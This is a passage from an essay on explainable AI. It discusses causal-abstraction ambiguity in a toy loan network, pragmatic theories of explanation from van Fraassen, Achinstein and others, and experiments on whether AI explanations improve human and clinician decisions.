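| Units copied from Ben's run into Ana's | What the units stand for | Ana's score | Program that predicts this score |
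|---|---|---|---|
| v and w | twice the debt | 24 | Program 1 |
| u and v | income minus debt | 17 | Program 2 |
| u and w | income minus debt | 17 | Program 2 |

These matches hold for every pair of applicants, so the network implements both programs under the definition of causal abstraction. It implements Program 2 in two different places.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this systematically. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the field's own criteria. Different circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could align with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it. They call this non-identifiability. Páez used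 the same word for parameters that nobody can infer from data. Here the researchers know every parameter, and the open question is which higher-level description to give.

Méloux and colleagues found several successful explanations of the same network. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think that each network has a unique explanation for researchers to uncover. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If an explanation keeps predicting a network's activations correctly, layer after layer and under interventions, it would be a miracle if it were not roughly true. That is a good reason to believe that a successful explanation describes something real, but not that it is the only one that could succeed.

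Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the unique explanation is the sum u − v − w itself, and that both programs are simplifications of it. The small example would then still have a unique explanation, but the unique explanation of a large network might be little more than its list of weights.

The two programs also conflict less here than they did at the start of the section. The programs' intermediate steps come in a definite order, but the network's final sum has no order. An engineer who says that the network "first works out twice the debt" claims more than the swaps have shown.

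### Translations that do the computing

In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many units, and the same units carry several variables at once. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to translate the activations into new quantities. They swap one of these quantities, then translate the result back. The freedom to choose this map creates a further difficulty.

Suppose the lender's computer runs Program 1, so that it holds an applicant's income and h. Someone proposes that it really works with the ratio of debt to income:

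Program 3: ratio = debt ÷ income, then score = income × (1 − 2 × ratio)

This also gives the right score to anyone with an income. To test it, the proposer copies Ben's ratio, 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2, into Cleo's run. The computer holds 55 and 30 for Cleo. The map converts these into an income of 55 and a ratio of about 0.27, replaces the ratio with 0.2, and converts back. A ratio of 0.2 means a debt of 11, so h becomes 22 and the computer finishes with 55 − 22 = 33. Program 3 predicts 55 × (1 − 0.4), which is also 33.

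The match is perfect, and it would be for any two applicants with an income. But the map calculated the ratio, which the lender's computer never does.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how powerful the map can be. Finding such a map would then reveal nothing about the network.

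Most studies avoid this extreme by allowing only linear maps, which can add and subtract multiples of the activations but can't divide one by another. That would exclude Program 3 but not Program 2, because income minus debt equals income minus half of h. If a tester replaces that quantity in Ana's run with Ben's 32 and leaves her debt at 15, the map converts these values back to an income of 47 and an h of 30, and the score is 17. So a tester limited to linear maps can still find Program 2 inside Program 1, although swapping h alone distinguished the two.

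The usual reason for the restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features linearly. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the restriction, and a linear map will miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly. But without the restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be for a given gain in accuracy. The formula for being hard to vary would allow researchers to count the map as part of the explanation, so that a more complex map lowers the explanation's score. This would count against Program 3, whose map is more complicated than the mechanism it is supposed to find. But researchers would still have to choose a measure of complexity, and different measures could favour different explanations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without assumptions about how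 networks encode information.

### Claims that hold whichever account is right

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the most developed reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). They accept that the available experiments often can't tell several explanations apart, and they call such a set of explanations an equivalence class. A claim is safe if it is true under every explanation in the set. For the three-unit network, "copying v and w from Ben's run gets Ana approved" and "each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 2" are both safe. "The network works out twice the debt" isn't safe, because it is true under one explanation but not under another.

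They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the kinds of intervention they used, and which explanations their evidence leaves open. They also match claims with evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The example below applies the ladder to a language model that sometimes refuses harmful requests.

| Kind of question | Example | Evidence that would answer it |
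|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go together with refusing? | Recordings of ordinary runs |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Runs with altered activations |
| Counterfactual | Would this change have made the model refuse this particular request? | A model of what stays fixed when the activations change |

Evidence for an answer higher in the table does not establish one lower down. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The proportion is rough because this was a pilot study that relied on judgements about what words such as "encodes" imply.

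A common example is inferring that a component is the mechanism because changing it changes the output. Overwriting v in the three-unit network changes Ana's score, but so does overwriting w. The experiment on v does not show that v is the only unit that carries information about her debt, or that the network could not work without it.

Joshi and colleagues seem too cautious about counterfactuals. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same day, but an engineer can run Ana's application twice, once with her own h and once with Ben's. If everything else in the program runs as before, the second run shows what would have happened. It is still difficult to say which human concept the altered numbers stand for, especially when changing them alters several things at once. Joshi and colleagues leave open the research question of when a swap inside a language model gives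 the counterfactual answer.

More varied experiments can rule out more explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetised iron filing with an unmagnetised one. Nobody can tell them apart by sight or weight, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, someone who only copied v and w together would never learn that the network stores the debt twice.

They also point to methods that provably recover a network's underlying variables if the data vary in the right ways. If a text's mood and topic always change together, no such method can separate them, so researchers know to collect texts in which one changes without the other. These guarantees give Sutter and colleagues the kind of answer they asked for, because each comes with explicit assumptions about how the variables are encoded or how they vary. Researchers still have to check in each study whether large language models satisfy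 those assumptions.

The task determines how much the remaining ambiguity matters. An engineer who wants the three-unit network to count debt only once can disconnect either v or w, which would work under every account of that network. An auditor who wants to know how a network will treat applicants unlike any it has processed has a harder problem, because explanations that fit all the experiments so far may lead to different predictions about those applicants.

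## Explanation as an answer to a particular person's question

An engineer may want to know how to modify a network, an auditor how to predict its behaviour, and a loan applicant why she was refused. Theories of explanation that are pragmatic in the philosophical sense hold that what counts as an explanation depends partly on such differences. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context determines which question someone has asked.

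On his theory, a why-question has three parts:

- the topic, which is the fact in question, such as the model's refusal of Ana;
- the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives that the questioner has in mind;
- the relevance relation, which fixes the sort of answer that the questioner wants, such as a cause or a purpose.

A direct answer has the form "the topic, in contrast to the alternatives, because A". It is true if the topic and A are true and the alternatives are false. The word "because" signals only that A is the sort of thing the questioner asked for.

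### Why Ana and not Ben?

The contrast class makes a difference as soon as Ana compares herself with other applicants.

| Ana's question | What the two applicants share | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse me and not Ben? | An income of 40 | Your debt is 15 and his is 8 |
| Why me and not Cleo? | A debt of 15 | Your income is 40 and hers is 55 |
| Why me and not Finn? | Neither figure | Mainly your debt: with his debt you would have scored 30, but with his income only 15 |
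| Why me and not Dan? | The refusal | None, because the model refused Dan too |

The first two answers name different factors, but both are true of the same model. In the last case, van Fraassen says the question does not arise, because the lender knows one of its presuppositions is false. The lender should correct Ana instead of looking for an answer.

The wording of a question often leaves the contrast open. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, repeats van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can mean why Adam and not Eve, why he ate it and did not throw it away, or why he chose the apple and not a pear. "Why did you refuse me a loan?" is ambiguous in the same way. If Ana means "instead of lending me less", the model cannot be used to answer her, because the loan amount is not one of its inputs. The bank procedure that compares a refused applicant with an approved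 reference profile uses a fixed contrast, which may not be the one she had in mind.

A causal theorist can accept all of this. Ana would score 24 with Ben's debt and 25 with Cleo's income, so interventions confirm the first two answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a contrast class only specifies more exactly what someone wants explained. A theory like Woodward's would face a problem only if people's interests also determined whether an answer to a fully specified question explains anything.

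### Causes, purposes and a tower

Van Fraassen thinks that the answer to a why-question depends on what kind of reason the questioner wants, which he calls the relevance relation. "Why does the blood circulate?" has the answer "because the heart pumps it" if the questioner wants a cause, and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" if the questioner wants a function. Similarly, if someone asks why a loan model counts debt double, the answer may be that a programmer typed a 2 or that the managers wanted fewer defaults, depending on what the questioner wants to know.

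Van Fraassen goes further with a story about a tower whose shadow spoils a terrace. The owner says he built the tower 175 feet high to honour Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 that year, and that its height determines the length of the shadow. A housemaid tells the visitor that the owner murdered his lover where the tower stands, and made it high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he first declared his love. In her account, the shadow explains the height. He concludes that the direction of explanation, which causal theorists illustrate with the flagpole, depends on the context.

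Critics reply that the owner's desire for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. That seems right. If a manager chose the multiplier of 2 because he wanted the model to refuse people with figures like Ana's, his wish would explain the multiplier, but the model's refusal of Ana still would not.

### Grading the answers

A direct answer can be a bad one, so van Fraassen also proposes ways to grade answers, though he is less confident about this part of his theory. He considers how probable A is given what the people involved accept, how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives, and whether a rival answer does better.

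One answer to a question can make another irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If we know only the university's overall rates, "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why it rejected Janet. Once we learn that she applied to the history department, her sex no longer changes the probability of rejection, so philosophers say that the department "screens off" her sex.

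### Any truth can explain any other

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon found a serious problem with the relevance relation. Salmon recalls studying the theory for about five years before noticing the problem in a discussion with Kitcher. The simplest form of the argument is as follows.

1. On van Fraassen's theory, A is relevant to a question if it stands in the question's relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class.
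2. The formal theory does not limit which relations can be relevance relations.
3. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs.
4. Take any two truths, for instance that the Danube flows into the Black Sea and that the model refused Ana. Define a relation with a single pair in it, which links the first truth to the second and its contrast class.
5. The fact about the Danube is now relevant by definition. So "because the Danube flows into the Black Sea" explains why the model refused Ana, and nothing else does, since nothing else stands in that relation.

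Van Fraassen could reply that the Danube answer gets a terrible grade because it does not make the refusal any more likely. So Kitcher and Salmon also used an example that would pass this test, which Lloyd and Anderson (1993) retell in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. The answer correctly describes the positions of the stars and planets, and an astrological theory implies the date.

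Lloyd and Anderson think the objection misreads van Fraassen. They quote his statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On their reading, accepted science first limits the possible factors, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Since astrology is not accepted science, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy before anyone evaluates an answer.

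But in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Kitcher and Salmon argue that such a limit would force him to admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides agreeing with what we observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson reply that we can find out which relations are objective only by consulting the best current science, so a stronger notion of objectivity would not change how anyone explains anything.

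That defence of van Fraassen's account works well for physics and medicine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it helps less when scientists agree on the facts but disagree about whether those facts amount to an explanation. This often happens in explainable AI. Two researchers can accept the same SHAP values for Ana and still disagree about whether the values explain why she was refused, and there is no established science of trained networks to settle the disagreement.

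### Explaining as an act

Peter Achinstein's rival theory starts with the act of explaining. According to Gaszczyk's summary in *Helping others to understand*, a person explains something by communicating about it, intending to make it understandable. Achinstein also requires the speaker to understand it. So the clerk who tells every refused applicant that their debts are too high, without having seen the formula, explains nothing to Ana, even though what he says is true of her.

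In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein argues that his own theory is pragmatic and van Fraassen's is not, perhaps because his theory always mentions a speaker or a listener, while van Fraassen's definition of a direct answer mentions neither once the topic, contrast class and relevance relation are fixed. SHAP has no intentions, so on Achinstein's view its numbers are not an act of explaining, though a lender can use them to explain something.

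Software designers have tried to apply this idea. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes a program, inspired by Achinstein, that adds interactive answers to an IBM credit approval system whose original explanations were static.

### The hypnotising explanation

If the point of explaining is its effect on an audience, a lot depends on which effect we choose. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* describes a case where the only aim is to make more oncologists trust a system's diagnoses. An explanation that hypnotised them would achieve that aim without containing anything about the system. It could be false or meaningless and still work, whereas the Danube answer is at least true.

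To solve this, the paper keeps the audience in the definition but makes the aim understanding instead of trust. Its "grasp-ability test" therefore uses what-if questions to check whether listeners understand.

One of its examples is a black applicant whose mortgage application an AI system has rejected. The bank submits ten invented applications as good as his, five from white applicants and five from black applicants. The system accepts all five from white applicants but only two from black applicants. The bank then discovers that the system has learned to associate African American names with poor areas, and poverty with repayment. To test whether the applicant understands this, someone asks him what would have happened if his name had sounded more like a white person's. He should answer that approval would have been more likely. A hypnotised applicant might be certain that the decision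 was right, but could only guess the answer.

The paper suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field. The scores would then depend heavily on who picks the questions. Suppose Ana's lender gave her the rule "refuse if debt exceeds 10". She would pass if the lender asked only about a debt of 10, but fail if it asked about an income of 50. The relevance relation has a similar problem, but this one is milder because anyone with access to the model can check each answer.

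### What a pragmatic theory can concede

The what-if questions in the grasp-ability test come partly from Woodward's causal theory, which raises the question of how many limits a pragmatic theory can accept before it becomes a causal one. Suppose Ana lives in Northgate, where most people have heavy debts and the lender refuses most applicants. Here are three answers to why the model refused her, and four limits we could impose on A.

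| Limit | The Danube flows into the Black Sea | She lives in Northgate | Her debt is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | passes | passes | passes |
| A makes the refusal more likely | fails | passes | passes |
| No rival answer screens A off | fails | fails | passes |
| Changing A could change the result | fails | fails | passes |

Van Fraassen already uses versions of the first three, and none of them mentions causes. They are enough here, because Northgate makes no further difference once we know Ana's income and debt. But suppose every applicant's monthly repayment is exactly 2% of their debt. Then repayments and debts predict refusals equally well, and each screens off the other. To find out which one the model uses, an engineer has to change one while holding the other fixed.

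Van Fraassen has an answer to cases like this. According to physics, sodium's atomic structure and its characteristic spectrum always occur together, but only the structure is relevant to some questions about a sodium sample. He can likewise say that Ana is asking for the figures that the program reads. This works only because somebody has already found out which figures those are, and finding that out is usually the difficult part with a trained network.

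I would draw the line between the two kinds of theory here. A pragmatist can accept the fourth limit for questions about what an output depends on without accepting it for every why-question. "Why does the lender count debt double?" may ask for a purpose, and no experiment on the model will reveal one. The pragmatist can also let the people involved choose the contrast and the amount of detail. But if she accepts the limit, she can't let their interests decide whether Ana's debt affected her score.

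### Understanding as success in use

Páez wants explainable AI to aim at understanding, which he defines by what a person can do. He follows the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. For Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, someone who understands a thing can tell what would have happened if circumstances had been different, and how to bring about a desired change. Páez adds that people can show understanding by repairing a system, improving it, profiting from it or gaming it.

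This account lets us test people's understanding by watching what they do, without guessing what is in their heads. It also allows standards of intelligibility to vary. De Regt notes that in the seventeenth century, people thought mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After Newton's success, gravity acting at a distance became the paradigm of intelligibility.

Páez prefers simple surrogates for a whole model to single counterfactuals, because users can follow the other branches of a decision tree to work out what would happen in other cases. Such a surrogate has to be "true enough" and "causal enough", and the context determines how much is enough. The small decision tree for the loan model approves everyone with a debt of 10 or less. As with the debt rule, Ana would get her loan if she followed the tree and paid her debt down to 10, but Eve would not get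 hers by following it.

If a lender's applicants all earned at least 40, that branch would never be wrong, and Páez could reasonably call it true enough. But someone has to compare the tree with the model to know this. Ana's success alone does not show that she understood the model, since the tree would have given her the same advice if her income had been 35.

### Explanatory pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. In their account, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that a person or program can give the audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for the purposes at hand.

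Their everyday example is a man called Mo, who says he understands his fridge because he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. He knows as much as before, but his purpose has changed from using the fridge to repairing it.

The people discussing whether a system is explainable set the purposes, which may not match what the audience wants. A lender may call its model explainable because applicants can see which figure to improve, while a regulator may disagree because applicants cannot tell whether the decision was fair. Nyrup and Robinson want such people to notice that they disagree about what applicants ought to be able to do.

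Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model from a Beijing hospital that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. It was 88% accurate on patients who were not in its training data. Its developers called it interpretable because it is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, most of them measures of brain activity that neuroscientists already use. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to researchers who want to compare it with earlier studies. They treat a physician's decisions about whether to deploy it and how to use it in reasoning about a patient as separate purposes with their own requirements.

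A simple model can still be hard to explain for some purposes. In another of their examples, a system predicts traffic jams at a junction from the activity in certain camera pixels. If the pixels show a road that leads to the junction, engineers can work out how roadworks there would affect the predictions. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the rule is just as simple, but nobody knows why it works or when it will stop working.

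The framework faces a version of Kitcher and Salmon's objection. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. If the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, and they believe in astrology, then an astrological account could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that an explanation rarely has only that purpose. They add that critics can object to the purpose itself, because doctors owe patients and relatives truthful information. They consider that objection stronger than denying that astrology ever explains.

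I'm not convinced that it is stronger in Ana's case. A lender that wants her to stop complaining could call the letter about her eight months in the job a good explanation for that purpose. Ana could rightly argue that the purpose is bad, but it is simpler to point out that the model never reads employment history. Nyrup and Robinson can say this too, if everyone agrees that accuracy is one of the purposes. They have a better answer to hypnosis, because it gives doctors no new ability to draw inferences. They describe misleading people into trust as parasitic on explaining, much as lying is parasitic on honest assertion.

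### Explanation as interaction

A conversation can reveal a purpose that a letter would miss. Ana might ask why the model refused her and not Ben, learn that it was because of her debt, and then ask whether a second job would help. Her second question has a new topic and a new contrast class, and the lender could not have known she would ask it. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026), by Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, revises the earlier framework to treat explanation as interaction instead of the transfer of information. It draws on Activity Theory, which studies people's activities along with their goals and tools. Its three cases concern feature attribution, interface design, and school lessons about AI.

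Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, similarly want researchers to study the timing, tone, persona and history of a conversation as part of the explanation. These probably affect whether Ana understands the answer. They can also make a false answer more convincing, so a study that varies them should measure what she can infer as well as how satisfied she is.

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) argue that explanations emerge from the model, the data, the explanation tool, the people and the setting together. They reject three assumptions that they find in much of explainable AI: that what needs explaining exists inside the model, that people can discover it there, and that the tools and people involved have a negligible effect on it.

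The philosopher Karen Barad developed this view from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. When physicists send particles through two slits, an interference pattern appears on a screen, but it disappears if they measure which slit each particle goes through. Barad concludes that a measurement does not reveal a state that existed independently of it. For explainable AI, Morreale and colleagues propose interfaces that present several explanations, even conflicting ones, for users to negotiate.

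They are right that the tools matter. SHAP and the gradient rank Ana's income and debt differently, and neither ranking existed until somebody chose a method and a reference point. But the comparison with quantum physics seems misleading, because reading the lender's weights does not change them, and Ana would score 24 with Ben's debt whoever ran the test. The explanation may emerge from a conversation, but the model already determined which answers to her question are correct.

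### Which of these views require truth

| View | Does an explanation have to be true? |
|---|---|
| Van Fraassen | Yes, for the answer to be correct |
| Achinstein | Yes, on Gaszczyk's reading |
| Gaszczyk | No |
| The grasp-ability test | It has to be reasonably accurate |
| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | Yes, if it is to give understanding |
| De Regt and Páez | No |
| Nyrup and Robinson | Only if the purpose requires it |
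| Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues | Faithfulness is one part of quality, alongside people's goals, tools and contexts |
| Morreale and colleagues | They reject the idea of a ready-made explanation in the model for it to match |

Páez associates giving up the truth condition mostly with the pragmatic theories of Achinstein and van Fraassen, but neither theory fits that description well. On van Fraassen's account, an answer that cites a falsehood is a false answer, even though he holds that someone can accept a theory about electrons while believing only what it implies about observable things.

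Gaszczyk gives up the condition that explanations must be true, because of how people teach. An expert who explains a subject to a child, then to a teenager and then to a colleague may tell the child things she knows are false. If explanations had to be true, she would not be explaining anything to the child. Gaszczyk thinks the expert is explaining, as long as she puts the child in a position to understand the subject at least partly.

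In a different argument, Páez objects to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who define understanding by correct what-if inferences. He thinks it is too strict to require that these inferences be true, because we can't check many of them by observation. This is a fair point about history or the climate, but it is much weaker for a model, since the lender can enter a debt of 10 and see whether Ana gets the loan. The what-if questions the lender can't check this way are mostly about Ana's life, such as whether she would have to borrow money for a car if she took the second job.

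## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

If the value of an explanation lies in what it does for its user, experiments can measure it. Researchers usually show some people a model's predictions and others the same predictions with explanations, then compare how well the two groups do. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people sort cases into categories. People who saw predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without AI help, but only 0.09 better than people who saw the predictions alone.

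That effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person who saw only predictions about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that explanations made no difference.

Even this may overstate the effect. Haag also rated the studies for risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, and the 0.05 could be due to chance. Feature attributions did a little better than examples or counterfactuals, but that difference could also be due to chance.

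In most of these experiments, explanations probably made little difference to how well people did. An average near zero could combine large benefits in some settings with large harms in others, and Haag found some variation of this kind, but most of it came from five of the 68 results. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results were fairly consistent.

### Five outcomes that come apart

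Suppose a loan officer at Ana's lender can overrule the model, and the lender starts giving her an explanation with each verdict. Several things might improve:

- she can predict what the model will do with the next application;
- she notices when the model has made a mistake;
- she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance;
- she makes better lending decisions overall;
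- she likes the explanations, or feels more confident.

These often don't rise together. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

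All four groups were about equally accurate. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw only its predictions, but much of the increase came in cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

People's confidence can also rise without their accuracy improving. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Participants answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and then saw an explanation of it, and they could change their own answer each time.

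| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while seeing the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Most participants would have done better by copying the model, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time.

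In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which they showed 3,800 people models that predicted apartment prices. Participants who could see the formula of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Seeing the formula also made participants worse at catching a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

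Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation for an AI's advice on managing diabetes. Rules helped participants identify which factor had led to the advice, while examples of similar cases did not. Both kinds seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people assess product reviews and answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

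Understanding a model better may not change people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by David Martens and others, who had a language model turn SHAP values into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw values 93% of the time, and in tests their understanding of the model tended to improve greatly. But they agreed with the model just as often as before.

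### How persuasion can raise accuracy

Cohen and colleagues also found a case where explanations helped a lot. They split 80 people into groups and gave them LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that the model answered about six in ten correctly. Each group saw something different alongside the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
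|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Because the model was right 60% of the time, accuracy follows from the other two columns:

accuracy = 0.6 × right answers accepted + 0.4 × wrong answers corrected

The model's explanations helped people correct more of its wrong answers and raised their overall accuracy. Only the group that saw the explanations scored above 60%, which anyone could have scored by copying the model. However, each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives the same test statistic for corrections and for accuracy, so one is probably a mistake. Even the best group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

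The formula also shows how an explanation could improve decisions just by being persuasive. Suppose it makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the right answers but correct 20 points fewer of the wrong ones. With a model that is right 60% of the time, accuracy changes by

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points

With a model that is right 90% of the time, it changes by

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 points

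The explanation is equally persuasive in both cases and need not contain anything true about the model. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of user studies of saliency maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little impact. The formula may also help to explain this finding.

The LSAT explanations seem to have done more than persuade, since people also corrected more wrong answers. In a separate experiment with 100 people on the visual puzzles, the model's explanations did not make people more accurate than its answers alone. One likely reason for the difference is that people can check a written argument against the wording of a question. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people rely too much on AI partly because checking it takes effort, and that explanations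 reduce this overreliance when they make checking easier.

Such an argument, like the clinical case for a drug dose, explains why an answer is right but not why the model gave it. That may be enough for someone who has to answer the question, but not for someone investigating why the model gets certain questions wrong.

### Learning when to trust a model

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think most experiments don't test explanations fairly because participants have no chance to learn from them. They re-analysed 74 studies that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and were never told whether they had been right.

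Synergy is the performance of people and AI together minus the performance of whichever does better alone. In studies that gave explanations without telling people the correct answers, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations. In studies that also gave the correct answers, it was 0.30, though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

This pattern makes sense, because a loan officer who learns which borrowers repaid could notice that the model tends to be wrong when it puts a lot of weight on debt, which the explanations alone could not show her. But the evidence for the pattern is still thin. None of the 74 studies varied whether people received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not make them more accurate. However, each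 participant made only 20 decisions after a short practice, which may be too few to learn much.

People may make better decisions when they have something specific to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself.

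General warnings seem less useful. In a study of 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested three ways to reduce overreliance on a model, including a permanent disclaimer and highlights on words the model was unsure of. All three reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally didn't make people's reliance more appropriate. People in some groups even became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

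### Experiments with doctors

Doctors should benefit more than most users from explanations, because they can check them against what they know about disease. They also have more to lose if an explanation misleads them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, and that explanations had mixed effects.

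Some of the clearest gains come from a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, who gave heatmaps to factory workers inspecting electronic products and to radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The factory workers did 7.7 percentage points better than colleagues who saw only the AI's predictions, and the radiologists did 4.7 points better. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), these experts were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Persuasion alone would not produce this kind of appropriate reliance.

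In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report a smaller gain. They built a system that explains its diagnoses with features that dermatologists use, and showed 76 dermatologists 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% with the system's diagnoses alone to 82.7% with explanations. But they all saw the explanations second, on the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look could help even a doctor who had forgotten the first.

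*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 101 American radiologists, who were each given 20 cases and randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

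Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors, but their figures do not support this very well. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time if they saw only a diagnosis. They did much worse with a list of possible diagnoses, following it 63% to 80% of the time. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

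GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, on 80% of the cases instead of 75%. That difference alone could account for up to 5 points of the advantage. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis was correct. But it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this left fewer cases in which the format could matter. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

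Other experiments found no clear benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, one of only eight studies it rated as having a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and a saliency map. The 0.8-point increase with the saliency map was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

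In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimates. It fell further, to 14.3 days, when they also saw explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the model's training, but this second drop was not significant. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model.

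Some of the ten participants did worse with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved, but ten people are too few to conclude much from.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

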